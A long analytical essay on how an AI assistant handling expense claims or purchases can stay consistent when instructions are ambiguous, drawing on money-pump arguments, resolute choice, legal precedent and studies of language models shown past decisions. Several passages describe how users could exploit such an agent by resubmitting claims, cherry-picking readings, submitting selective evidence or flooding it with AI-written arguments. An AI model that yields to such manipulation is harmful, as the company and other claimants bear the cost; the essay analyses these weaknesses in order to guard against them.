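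The policy fails if copies of the assistant don't share the record. Suppose nine out of ten offers reach a copy that has the record of the rejected sturdy chairs. The tenth reaches a copy without it, which is equally likely to use either reading. The chance that a paid offer succeeds is then 1 in 20, so the dealer needs 20 attempts on average to sell the chairs back once. That is more than the two needed when no copy has the record, but still not many for a dealer who sends automated messages.

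Remembering rejected options also fails if the assistant keeps a separate record for each dealer. One dealer could make the free swap and another could offer the sturdy chairs for a fee, and the company would lose money even if neither dealer knew about the other. The assistant should therefore keep one record for the company that covers every dealer who might supply its chairs. If it works for several companies, it should keep a separate record for each, because when one company gives up sturdy chairs and another pays for the same model, neither has necessarily paid for something it could have kept.

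### Why cherry-picking survives

Even a perfect record of rejected options wouldn't stop the engineer from collecting $280 instead of $200 by having one layover treated as travel and the next as work. The assistant turns down overtime for the first trip and meals for the second. Neither payment is worse than the other, so Thornley's policy allows both decisions. The same is true if the trips belong to different engineers, since no rejected option is better than what each engineer gets.

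The policy also doesn't stop anyone from asking again. If the assistant refuses an overtime claim nine times and approves it the tenth time, the policy allows the approval because it is the same option the assistant turned down before, not a strictly worse one.

It may even allow the company to pay for both meals and overtime on one trip. Suppose an undeserved payment lowers the score by two points. Paying both then scores 8 whether the layover is travel or work. Paying for meals alone scores 10 if it is travel and 0 if it is work, and paying overtime alone scores the reverse, so neither is better than paying both on both readings. Levi's rule of E-admissibility would have excluded the double payment from the original list, because it isn't the best option on either reading. An assistant that remembered the whole list and applied Levi's rule to it when the second claim arrived would refuse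 to pay twice, but it would still let the engineer choose a different reading for each trip.

The company could try applying the Caprice Rule to all of the engineer's trips together, counting every dollar it pays as a cost. Treating the first layover as travel and the second as work costs $280. Treating the first as work and the second as travel costs $120, because the company pays the smaller claim of $60 each time. Both combinations use each reading once. If the assistant knew about both trips before deciding either claim, the rule would forbid the $280 combination but allow the $120 one, which gives the engineer the less favorable reading both times.

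## Is there a reason to keep to an earlier reading?

An assistant that kept to its first reading would avoid both the money pumps and cherry-picking. But it may have picked that reading arbitrarily, and it is hard to say why such a choice in January should decide a claim in May.

Gustafsson thinks that having adopted a reading earlier is no reason to keep to it. Under his principle of Decision-Tree Separability, whether an agent's choice is rational depends only on the options it can still reach. Abandoned options therefore don't matter to the choice, and neither do past plans or readings.

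History can still matter if it changes what the agent gets. Gustafsson defines an outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, and he treats two outcomes as different if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose the company wants to treat its engineers alike. Then paying one engineer overtime after refusing it to a colleague with the same layover is a different outcome from paying the first engineer who asks, and the assistant may take that difference into account. This reason doesn't apply if a company only wants good chairs.

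### A money pump that forces a careful agent to pay

Gustafsson uses the principle to build the Precaution Money Pump, in which an agent with preferential gaps has to pay if it is rational by his standard. In a version with chairs, the assistant has the sturdy set on order, and the dealer announces four offers in advance. Each time the assistant refuses an offer, the dealer makes the next one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Durability | Price |
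|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay one unit to end the offers | A-: the sturdy chairs, minus one unit | 9 | 3 |
| 2. Pay two units to end the offers | A--: the sturdy chairs, minus two units | 8 | 2 |
| 3. Change to the cheap chairs for free | B: the cheap chairs | 4 | 10 |
| 4. Pay one unit to change to the cheap chairs | B-: the cheap chairs, minus one unit | 3 | 9 |

If the assistant refuses all four, it keeps A, which scores 10 and 4, for free. It reasons backward from the last offer:

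1. At offer 4, it chooses between B- and A. Neither is better on both readings, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, accepting gives it B. Refusing might lead to B-, which is worse than B, or to A, which isn't better than B. Refusing therefore risks a loss with no clear gain, so the assistant would accept.
3. At offer 2, refusing would lead to B. There is a gap between A-- and B, so the assistant might choose either.
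4. At offer 1, paying gives it A-. Refusing might lead to A--, which is worse than A-, or to B, which isn't better than A-. The assistant therefore pays.

The agent has now paid one unit for chairs it could have kept for free, and the dealer hasn't had to exchange anything. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could ask for a large sum to go away and threaten a long series of similar rounds if the agent refuses.

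The assistant could refuse all four offers. But it would have to trust itself to keep A at the end, and under Gustafsson's principle its earlier choices give it no reason to do so. Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than a rejected option would justify that trust, because an assistant that had refused B for free would not pay for it later.

An assistant that treats each offer as the last also avoids this pump. It refuses the first two offers because A is better than A- and A-- on both readings. It may later pay for the cheap chairs, but never for the chairs it already has. The pump therefore works only on an assistant that looks ahead and doesn't trust its own later choices.

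### Six versions of resolute choice

The literature contains six versions of resolute choice, or sticking to an earlier plan, and Gustafsson rejects each as a reply to money-pump arguments.

| Version | What happens once the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to. | It is irrational to act against one's overall preference at the moment of choice. |
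| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan. | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational. |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan. | Adopting a plan doesn't take away the ability to do something else. |
| Second-Order | It keeps its preferences but also has a higher-level preference for being steadfast. | Anything it cares about already belongs in its ordinary preferences. |
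| Fine-Grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | It is irrational to care about a past plan, or about having been money-pumped, for its own sake. |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to. | If it has no preference either way, nothing seems irrational about departing from the plan. |

A supporter of the Counter-Preferential Approach can reply that following the plan still gives the agent more than it would have had without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant once the agent wants to deviate, because the agent now has an alternative it prefers to following the plan.

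Some of these objections matter less to a company than to a philosopher. A company can withdraw its assistant's permission to change orders, which makes the Constraint Approach literally true. Gustafsson replies that such a lock is an extra option that wasn't in the original problem, and that it could be too expensive to be worth choosing, but the company can check the price. It could also train the assistant to prefer durable goods, as in the Revision Approach. Gustafsson would take this as a sign that the old preferences were irrational, but the training would still stop the fees.

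### Keeping to a plan when nothing favors leaving it

The Conservative Approach suits acceptable readings best because it never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the assistant plans at the start to refuse all four of the dealer's offers. At offer 4, it doesn't prefer B- to A, so it follows the plan and keeps A. Knowing this, it can safely refuse the earlier offers too. The approach wouldn't help the job candidate with circular preferences, who prefers each new contract to the current one.

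An assistant that plans to read "good value" as "durable" can apply that plan to desks and lamps nobody had mentioned when it made the plan, whereas a plan about particular offers gives no guidance on different ones. The plan to read "good value" as "durable" also covers other people's claims, so it can prevent cherry-picking, which a memory of rejected options could not.

But the assistant has to remember both readings. If it forgets on Friday that "good value" could mean durable, it will compare the chairs only on price and prefer the cheap ones. The Conservative Approach will then let it abandon its plan, although only its memory has changed. Its record should therefore include both the reading it chose and the one it rejected.

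Gustafsson objects that, at the last offer, the assistant has no reason to avoid B-. When it planned to keep A, it didn't prefer that plan to the one ending in B-. It passed over B- only because it could have had B instead, and B is no longer available. He concedes that taking B- would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but he doesn't think this affects the choice at offer 4.

This argument shows that the assistant may take B-, but not that it must give up A. Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach is compatible with his principle as long as nobody calls it a requirement of rationality. An assistant could therefore follow it as a habit and end up with its chairs and its money. His argument still implies that the assistant was irrational to refuse the first offer, even if it was certain to keep A. That conclusion is strange, because the assistant lost nothing.

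*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disagrees with Gustafsson on the larger question of whether a rational agent must have a complete ranking. It cites Petersen's rule as a way for agents with gaps in their rankings to avoid exploitation. It adds that most utility functions are too complex for any agent to maximize coherently, so even an agent with a complete ranking would often have to approximate.

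### Does a decision create a reason?

If deciding on a reading gave the assistant a reason to keep to it, the sunk-cost objection would fail. In *Are intentions reasons?*, John Broome (2001) denies that intentions create reasons. If they did, an agent could justify an unjustified action just by intending it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection.

Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, illustrates the problem with a patient who decides to take a lethal drug after his doctor wrongly tells him it will cure him. If his decision gave him a reason to take the drug, the fact that it will kill him would presumably outweigh that reason. But with milder and milder drugs, which cause only pain, then discomfort, then irritation, the harm would at some point be too small to outweigh that reason, and a mistaken decision would have made itself correct.

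Broome nevertheless thinks that an agent must carry out its intention unless it deliberately gives it up. If its options are incommensurable, so that no reason settles the choice, this requirement keeps it from switching between them without deciding to. But it can give up the intention without a reason, so its first decision is easily undone. By this standard, an assistant committed to durability would be at fault if it absentmindedly ordered cheap chairs, but not if it had deliberately dropped the commitment first.

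In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) explains why such a demand needn't create a reason. Rationality requires that if you intend an end, you also intend what you believe is a necessary means to it. It doesn't follow that you have a reason to take the means, because you could also meet the requirement by giving up the end. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends a version of this view in which the requirement is either to intend the means or not to intend the end. Broome leaves open whether we have any reason to do what rationality requires, and says he was careless to write earlier as if we did.

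In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann discusses a more exact statement from Broome's 2013 work. An agent that intends to do something must later either still intend it or be considering whether to do it, unless a "cancelling event" has happened in between. Reconsidering whether to do it is such an event. Learning something new isn't on Broome's list, although it may lead the agent to reconsider.

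A bare intention gives an expenses assistant weak protection against people who keep asking, as they did for discounts in Project Vend. An engineer who resubmits a claim is asking the assistant to reconsider, and if it does, its earlier intention no longer binds it.

Heinzelmann objects that the demands of consistency can conflict. One requires an agent to intend what it believes it ought to do, and another requires it to keep its earlier intentions. Suppose an assistant committed to durability comes to believe that it ought to buy cheap chairs, but doesn't reconsider the commitment. No choice of chairs would then satisfy both demands. Heinzelmann argues that rationality is better understood as responding to the reasons one has. On that view, the evidence about what the company wants would matter more than the assistant's consistency.

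Cullity accepts the bootstrapping objection but argues that decisions can change our reasons in other ways. A shopper who is already in line with the wrong toothpaste may have no reason to go back for a slightly cheaper and better tube, and a company that has bought forty sturdy chairs may have a reason to order matching ones.

Cullity also imagines choosing between vacations in Melbourne and Tasmania when neither is better. Once he has decided on Tasmania, he has a reason to accept a map of Tasmania but not one of Melbourne. His decision removes what had been a sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, since he can't sensibly do both, but it doesn't add a reason to go to Tasmania. The decision has these effects only if he will act on it. If he may still go to Melbourne, he lacks that reason to accept the map of Tasmania. Similarly, an assistant that may change its reading next week lacks a reason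 to get spare parts for sturdy chairs.

Cullity makes an exception for group decisions. If a group decides something by a fair process, fairness can give its members a reason to respect the result, even if they decided wrongly. For example, if the engineers and the finance department agreed that layovers count as travel, the assistant would have a reason to honor that agreement. It would have no such reason to honor a reading it had picked by itself.

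### Judging a whole series of choices

Some philosophers think that rationality applies to a series of choices as well as to each choice. They often discuss Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He is attached to a device that causes pain, and he earns more money at each higher setting. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no money or pain, to the last, where he is rich and in agony. If he acts on each preference in turn, he ends up at the last setting.

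Thoma's *Preferences* (2024) discusses Chrisoula Andreou's solution from *Choosing Well*. Andreou argues that we also judge outcomes as good, poor or terrible, and that a rational agent shouldn't end up in a worse category than it could have reached. No single increase clearly takes the man from a good outcome to a merely acceptable one, so this standard helps only if he applies it to the whole series. He has to stop at some setting even though he would prefer the next one.

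Thoma replies that preferences alone are often enough if we may judge a whole series. One rule excludes an option if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything it likes less than that option. Applied to the chairs, this rule excludes A-, because the assistant prefers A both to A- and to anything it likes less than A-. Both A and B remain acceptable. The assistant has an easier task than the self-torturer, because it can avoid A- without ever turning down something it prefers.

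According to the opposing view, time-slice rationality, all requirements of rationality apply at a single moment. Even if that is right, the company bears the combined result of all the assistant's sessions, so it has a reason to care about the whole series.

Judging the series still doesn't require the assistant to keep one reading. It may switch any number of times when changes are free. Thoma's rule would have the same defect as the Caprice Rule if applied to the engineer's two layovers. It would exclude the $280 combination but allow the $120 one.

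### Why a company might want a committed assistant

Broome describes Joseph Raz's view that we have a reason to be rational agents, with the abilities and habits this involves, because of the good things it lets us achieve. According to Raz, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to meet every demand of rationality on every occasion. Broome finds the first claim very plausible and doesn't dispute the second.

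A company that builds an assistant chooses the assistant's habits. It can have a good reason to build one that keeps its commitments, even if the assistant would have no reason to keep this commitment when considering one claim in isolation.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) shows what a person gains from such a commitment. In its example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them can press one of two buttons. The robot may commit to doing A for button 1 and B for button 2, or the reverse. If it commits to neither, it may still have a plan for each button, but the person doesn't know what it is.

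The two commitments are equally good, and either is better than none. With a commitment, the person always gets the right task by pressing the right button. If the robot chose at random, the person would get the right task half the time. Similarly, an engineer who knows that layovers count as travel can have a proper dinner and leave her email unanswered, and one who knows that they count as work can do the reverse. If the reading may change before she files her claim, she can't plan for either. Courts and agencies cite the same kind of reliance as a reason to follow precedent.

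Commitment can also win the trust of other companies. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyzes a game in which one player decides whether to accept a contract and the other then decides whether to honor it. Suppose an honored contract is worth 5 to each side. If the assistant exploits the contract, its company gets 8 and the supplier loses 2. With no contract, both get 0. A supplier that expects exploitation will refuse, so if it can predict the assistant's plan, the assistant earns 5 by planning to comply and 0 by planning to exploit. According to the paper, such predictions are reasonable if the supplier has evidence of past conduct, or if both sides are AI agents and one can simulate the other.

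The argument doesn't cover milder exploitation. If the assistant plans to take 6 and leave the supplier 1, the supplier will still accept, and the assistant gains by not complying fully. The paper concludes that outside incentives may still be needed to secure full compliance. Choosing whichever acceptable reading of "prompt delivery" suits one's own side may be this kind of mild exploitation, which the supplier could prevent by insisting on settling the reading before it signs.

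### When a commitment should give way

An assistant that keeps to its first reading can lose a lot if that reading was wrong. Suppose it decides in January, for no particular reason, that layovers count as work. In April, the finance department writes that it had always meant them to count as travel. On the scores used earlier, paying overtime is now worth 0 and paying for meals is worth 10. If the assistant kept to its first reading for another 40 claims, it would lose 400 points, the same as 400 correction fees.

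The Conservative Approach avoids this loss. The letter leaves only one acceptable reading, so the assistant now prefers to pay for meals and can abandon its plan. But weaker evidence might not be enough. For example, an old draft of the policy might make it 80 percent likely that the author meant layovers to count as travel. "Work" would still be an acceptable reading, so an assistant that required a better score on every acceptable reading would keep its commitment. But the draft would also be evidence that the author had a meaning in mind, which would make it reasonable to use probabilities. Paying for meals would then score 8 on average and paying overtime 2, so the company would want the assistant to change.

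A more useful commitment would have these terms:

1. When the assistant first settles an ambiguity, it records the reading it chose, the other acceptable readings, and its evidence about what the company meant.
2. It applies the chosen reading to every later case of the same kind, whoever asks and however they word the request.
3. It reopens the question only for evidence that isn't already in the record and bears on what the company meant or now needs. The company must be the source of the evidence or be able to check it.
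4. After reopening the question, it changes its reading only if all the evidence together favors another one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Asking again adds nothing to the record, so the tenth request gets the same answer as the first. If an engineer has a 20 percent chance of a favorable reading, she can't raise it by resubmitting her claim or rewording the question, because the assistant chooses a reading only once.

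New arguments are harder to handle than repeated requests. If an engineer points out a sentence in the policy that the assistant overlooked, the assistant should treat it as new evidence. But if the assistant also reconsidered whenever she gave a new argument about sentences it had already taken into account, she could have another AI system write a hundred arguments and submit them one at a time. It would be safer to send such arguments to the finance department, which can change the policy if it finds one convincing.

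The evidence can also be selective. Suppose the company's files contain five old memos that treat layovers as travel and five that treat them as work. An engineer who wants overtime will submit only the memos that favor her, and all of them may be authentic. The assistant should respond by searching the files or asking the company, and decide only after it has the other five memos.

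## How does following precedent limit the choice of readings?

An assistant that commits to a reading has to apply it to every later case of the same kind. But no two layovers are quite alike, so it also needs a way to tell which cases are the same kind. Courts face this problem when they follow precedent, which means letting an earlier decision constrain later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, where a court follows an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, where it follows one because they are similar.

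A precedent is public, whereas a commitment may be in a file that only the assistant reads. Engineers can therefore look up a precedent, cite it in their own claims and complain if the assistant ignores it. A court that doesn't want to follow a precedent can distinguish it, by showing that the new case differs in a relevant way, or overrule it, which also ends its force in later cases. Lower courts can distinguish a higher court's decisions but can't overrule them.

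*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares judges with AI models and cites the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought that precedent essentially means judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. This requirement is stricter than the Conservative Approach, which lets an agent leave its plan whenever it prefers to.

### Why follow an earlier decision?

Suppose the assistant pays one engineer overtime for a layover and refuses it to a colleague whose layover was just like hers. The colleague can complain that the company treated her worse than someone in the same position, even though "travel" is an acceptable reading. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* about AI systems whose output is partly random. Using such systems for important decisions could make those decisions more arbitrary and so undermine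 the rule of law, which requires that laws apply equally.

Another reason to follow precedent is that people rely on earlier readings. An engineer who has planned her layover around one reading loses out if the assistant then changes it. Even people who haven't yet relied on a decision benefit from predictability, since the engineers can plan their trips and the finance department its budget. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that reasoning from precedents makes the law more stable and predictable. Precedent also leaves later judges fewer acceptable readings to choose from, according to He and colleagues.

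Equal treatment seems a poor reason to repeat a mistake, but this objection has little force when both readings were acceptable, because the first decision was then not a mistake. Reliance and predictability are reasons to follow the first decision only if people know about it, since the engineers can't plan around a precedent hidden in the assistant's log.

### Dworkin's argument from integrity

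The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a further reason in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a society divided over abortion whose legislature forbids it for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. Most people would reject this "checkerboard" law, although it might seem a fair compromise because it gives each side part of what it wants. Each side should also prefer it to total defeat, because it prevents some of what that side considers unjust. Dworkin concluded that besides fairness and justice, people value what he called integrity, which a government has if it acts on a single coherent set of principles. The checkerboard law lacks integrity because any principle that justifies how it treats one group of women condemns how it treats the other.

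An assistant that applies one reading to half the engineers and another to the rest creates the equivalent of a checkerboard law, but one that nobody voted for. The principle of integrity would rule this out even if each engineer had the same chance of getting either reading.

In Caputo's account, Dworkin's ideal judge first discards interpretations that don't fit enough of the past decisions, then chooses the remaining one that shows the community's law in the best moral light. If the assistant had treated nearly every earlier layover as work, the "travel" reading would be discarded for lack of fit. If it had decided only two claims, one each way, both readings might survive, and it would have to choose the one that made better sense of the policy as a whole.

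Dworkin applied integrity to matters of principle and demanded much less consistency in matters of policy. In his view, a government that subsidizes one manufacturer for economic reasons needn't subsidize the next. An overtime claim seems closer to a matter of principle, because the company has made its staff a promise. Nobody has a right to sturdy chairs, so the reason to follow precedent when buying furniture is to save money.

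### Two competitors and one tax

The US case *IBM v. United States* (1965) shows how far a demand for equal treatment can go. In 1955 the IRS privately told Remington Rand, IBM's competitor in large computers, that a federal tax on business machines didn't apply to its products. A few months later, IBM asked for the same ruling on its own computers. The IRS replied more than two years later that the tax applied to them. It also withdrew Remington Rand's exemption, but only for the future, so IBM owed tax for years in which its competitor owed none.

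The Court of Claims ordered a refund. The IRS could choose whether its rulings applied to the past, but the court held that the IRS had abused that power by treating the two competitors differently. IBM could therefore win whether or not the tax covered computers.

Later law kept the decision narrow. In 1976 Congress provided that taxpayers generally can't cite private rulings as precedent. In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit refused to extend the *IBM* decision to a company that hadn't requested its own ruling. Courts have also generally held that people must pay a tax they owe even if the IRS mistakenly excused someone else from it.

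These limits make sense if the tax law has a right answer, since otherwise one official's mistake could excuse a whole industry. They are harder to defend when both readings are acceptable. A rule that protects only people who ask would also be a bad model for the expenses assistant, because it would favor engineers who know to ask. If the company published each decision and applied it to everyone, nobody would need to ask.

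### Horty's ranking of reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal account of what a precedent requires. It describes each case by factors, which are facts that favor one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) traces this approach to CATO, an earlier program for legal argument, and explains that the outcome of a case shows which side's reason the court preferred. According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a precedent in Horty's "reason model" consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is one or more factors favoring the winner.

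Each decision ranks the winning reason above every combination of the loser's factors that were present in the case. Any larger set of factors favoring the winner that includes this reason also outranks those combinations, because adding a factor in the winner's favor can't weaken the winner's case. A new decision is allowed only if adding its ranking to all the earlier ones doesn't place any reason both above and below another.

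Suppose the assistant receives claims for three layovers.

| Layover | Factors for travel | Factors for work | What the assistant may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Between flights; free to leave the airport | Client work; normal working hours | Either |
| May | Between flights | Client work | Work only |
| June | Between flights; free to leave the airport; hotel room paid for by the company | Client work | Either |

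In March, the assistant has no precedents to follow. It decides that the layover was work and gives "client work" as its reason. After that decision, client work outranks being between flights, being free to leave the airport, and both combined.

The May layover falls on a Saturday, outside the engineer's normal working hours, but the assistant still has to treat it as work because the March decision didn't rely on working hours. The only possible reason for calling the layover travel is that she was between flights, and in March client work outranked that reason.

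In the June case, the company has paid for a hotel room, which the earlier rankings don't cover. The assistant may follow the March decision, or it may distinguish that decision and treat the layover as travel because of the hotel room. It can't give "between flights" as its whole reason, since that would contradict the March ranking. If it chooses travel because of the room, the room outranks client work from then on. The assistant must then also choose travel for the next engineer who has a company-paid room and does client work on a weekend. If she had worked during normal hours, the question would still be open, because in June the assistant didn't rank the room above client work and working hours combined.

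Horty's other version, the result model, treats all the winner's factors as the reason, so it constrains only cases that are at least as strong for the winner as the precedent was. Under this model, the March decision would rest on both client work and normal working hours, so the assistant could treat the Saturday layover as travel. A precedent therefore constrains more cases if the assistant records the reason it relied on as well as the facts and the outcome.

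### What the ranking prevents

The reason model limits cherry-picking because the size of a receipt isn't a factor. The engineer could collect $280 from two layovers if the assistant read them differently. But if the layovers have the same factors, both must count as travel or both as work, and she gets only $200. As long as the assistant identifies the same factors each time, asking again or rewording the claim doesn't help her, and her colleagues get the same reading.

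The model also prevents the chair dealer from exploiting the assistant. When the assistant gives up the sturdy chairs for the cheap ones, it ranks "cheaper" above "more durable". Paying to change back would reverse that ranking, so it must refuse. But if the dealer introduced a new factor, perhaps a longer warranty on the sturdy chairs, the assistant would be free to distinguish the new choice from its earlier one and switch back.

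The model's weak point is that anyone who can add factors freely can distinguish any case. The company therefore needs to fix the list of factors and control changes to it. CATO offers a partial defense by arranging factors in a hierarchy, so one side can answer a supposed difference by pointing to a related factor. If an engineer says her layover was different because she rested in an airport lounge rather than a hotel room, the company can reply that both gave her a place to rest.

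Factors that are either present or absent also don't capture degree. One short email and eight hours of report writing may both count as "client work" unless the company sets a threshold. The order of the cases also matters. If the June claim had come first, the assistant might have given priority to the hotel room before it considered the March claim. Users may therefore try to choose which case the assistant decides first.

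The ranking can also become inconsistent. One copy of the assistant might classify a claim as travel at the same moment that another classifies a similar claim as work, and a third claim might then resemble both. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) models a way to resolve such conflicts between precedents based on the time of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. A company could give the finance department's decisions priority over the assistant's, and otherwise decide in advance whether the older or newer decision takes priority.

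### Case libraries for AI

Researchers have proposed giving AI systems collections of decided cases to supplement written rules. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build such a collection for legal questions that people ask a chatbot. They collected 33 initial cases, many from an online legal advice forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts discussed which details affected the kind of reply they considered appropriate. For a mobile game company asking about legal strategy, these included where it operated and whether children played its games. GPT-4 then generated variants of a case by changing one such detail at a time.

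In the final stage, members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each case, from a refusal to a specific answer, and can edit the replies. The repository stores the cases with these judgments. The experts' list of details could serve the same purpose as Horty's factors and help a system find similar cases. Since the repository isn't part of any one model, a company could keep it when it replaced its assistant.

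The finance department could also use invented cases for expense claims, deciding a dozen imaginary layovers before anyone filed a claim. This would reduce the influence of whichever real case came first. But Feng and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases may make weak precedents, so each imaginary layover should state all the relevant facts and leave only the meaning of the policy in doubt.

Caputo's two criticisms of the repository are that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the stored decisions to a new case, and that letting experts choose the relevant details excludes other people's views. Caputo has since begun working with the researchers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty of learning from examples with a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son what to do. The son can't tell from this alone which parts of his father's behavior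 to copy.

Caputo suggests that members of the public choose general principles, decide borderline cases that a model generates from them, and explain their decisions. The system would store the principles, cases and explanations together. If people who started from different principles reached the same answer, they would have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, an engineer and an accountant might agree that a layover with four hours of client work counts as work, one because the engineer earned the money and the other because the company can bill for it.

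Kolt and colleagues discuss precedent and case repositories as part of a research program that applies legal methods to AI. They point out that developers' guidelines often explain a principle such as fairness with only a few examples, while courts keep adding decisions about real disputes. They suggest adapting lawyers' search tools so that AI systems in other fields can find the relevant rules. Neither *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* nor Caputo's essay tests whether precedents make a model more consistent.

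### Do precedents improve decisions?

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tests a system that decides new cases from past ones. The system stores a group's earlier decisions and, for each new case, retrieves the 15 with the most similar text. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the system derives the new decision from the precedents.

The researchers compared this method with applying written guidelines. The tasks were to predict whether moderators in three Reddit communities had removed a comment, and how toxic each of two groups of social media users would find a post. In four of the five groups, precedents improved accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points for language models and by 16 to 23 points for human participants. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, neither improvement was statistically significant.

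After reviewing the past cases, the human participants also made a decision without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. The benefit apparently came from having to follow the precedents they had selected rather than from seeing them.

The samples were small, and the human test for one community used a single batch of ten comments. Past decisions may also have helped because they revealed unwritten norms, which a short expense policy may not have. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee consistency, because a model that must follow the precedents it selects can still switch readings by selecting different ones next time. A company would therefore have to check how the model selects precedents too.

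### What recorded decisions do to a model

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied how past cases affect decisions much like the expense assistant's. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote borderline requests. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some attempts and denied on others.

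A customer wants a refund for a game because an update removed its cooperative mode. He bought it nine days ago and has played for three hours, but the policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play. The researchers showed the model three similar cases that would be denied under the policy's rules. The model denied the new request all six times when those cases were recorded as denied, and approved it all six times when the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals.

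For each request, the researchers wrote three similar cases that deserved approval and three that deserved denial, then varied the decisions recorded for them. Without any past cases, the model approved 55.1 percent of the requests.

| Recorded decision | Approval rate beside cases that deserved approval | Approval rate beside cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
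| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The two extreme results are roughly what Horty's account would predict. In the game example, one past customer had played for 120 hours over 200 days. If that customer got a refund, someone who played for three hours has an even stronger claim. Conversely, if the company refused customers who met every condition, it should refuse one who didn't. However, Yao and colleagues weren't testing Horty's account, and their past cases weren't always stronger or weaker than the new request in every respect.

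The results are more troubling when the records are correct. Neither an approval for someone who met every condition nor a denial for someone who plainly failed one settles a borderline request. Yet the model approved 44.1 percent of requests after seeing such approvals and 28.7 percent after seeing such denials, both lower than its rate without past cases. It seems to have followed the denials without properly distinguishing them from the new request. The approvals may have drawn its attention to what the new request lacked.

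That could be sensible if it led the model to the right answer more often, but the effect wasn't only a correction of excessive generosity. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests. When no decisions were shown, the model's approval rate was lower after past cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, by about 25 points on requests the annotators would approve and 23 points on those they would deny.

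Recorded decisions mattered most when the past cases were near-copies of the request. Changing those decisions from denials to approvals raised the approval rate by 43 points for near-copies, but by only 9 points when the past cases came from another request under the same policy. An assistant that retrieves old decisions may therefore become more consistent when an engineer resubmits almost the same claim, but not when a colleague submits one for a somewhat different layover.

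Recorded denials don't bind the model, even when a new request is nearly identical to a denied one. If each request had a 5.6 percent chance of approval despite those denials, someone who asked ten times would have a 44 percent chance of at least one approval. A company that wants binding precedent would do better to have the model identify the factors and ordinary software apply Horty's consistency test, though the model could still identify different factors each time.

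### Who can overrule?

A stored decision may be wrong. In another experiment, which used invented policies, Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions. This moved the model's new decisions toward the errors by about 18 points on their scale, and by 40 points when they instead reversed the cases that the search was most likely to return. Most of this effect disappeared when a model decided each retrieved case again from its facts before the case was shown.

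That check is suitable for finding errors but not for choosing between acceptable readings. If the assistant decided the March layover again, it might choose the travel reading this time, and the company would be back to switching between readings. The assistant should therefore report a suspected error to someone authorized to correct it, and follow the old decision in the meantime unless that decision is clearly outside the policy.

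Feng and colleagues let the public help judge and revise cases before a system uses them. Chen and Zhang's method treats past decisions as reliable and has no step for overruling them. Caputo wants the public to oversee how models extend precedents, much as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's reading. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that help write the law governing them could end up writing their own rules. They suggest that people keep the power to make important legal decisions and to intervene.

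In a company, the finance department is the obvious authority because it owns the policy. The assistant could distinguish precedents using the approved list of factors, but only the department could overrule them or add a factor. When the department overrules a precedent, it should publish the change and apply it to all engineers from the same date, so that none of them ends up in IBM's position.

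## Can users exploit an agent that follows precedent?

An assistant that follows precedent reads identical layovers the same way, so the engineers can't each collect on whichever reading suits them. But its decision on the first claim of each kind now governs all later ones, and the engineers may be able to choose which claim comes first.

Suppose 700 engineers each have a layover with $140 of meals and $60 of overtime, and 300 each have one with $60 of meals and $140 of overtime. The company covers meals if a layover counts as travel and overtime if it counts as work. It pays $116,000 if every layover counts as travel, $84,000 if every layover counts as work, and $140,000 if each engineer gets the reading she prefers. Following precedent prevents the $140,000 bill as long as all the layovers are of the same kind. But an engineer who prefers the travel reading can raise the bill from $84,000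 to $116,000 by getting her claim approved first, because that one decision sets the reading for every later claim.

### How majorities can go in a circle

Legal scholars have studied this problem in courts where several judges vote. Suppose a panel of three models settles the company's expense claims by majority vote. The panel is choosing among three rules for layovers: always treat them as travel, always treat them as work, or decide by the hours worked.

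| Model | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel | Work | Hours |
| 2 | Work | Hours | Travel |
| 3 | Hours | Travel | Work |

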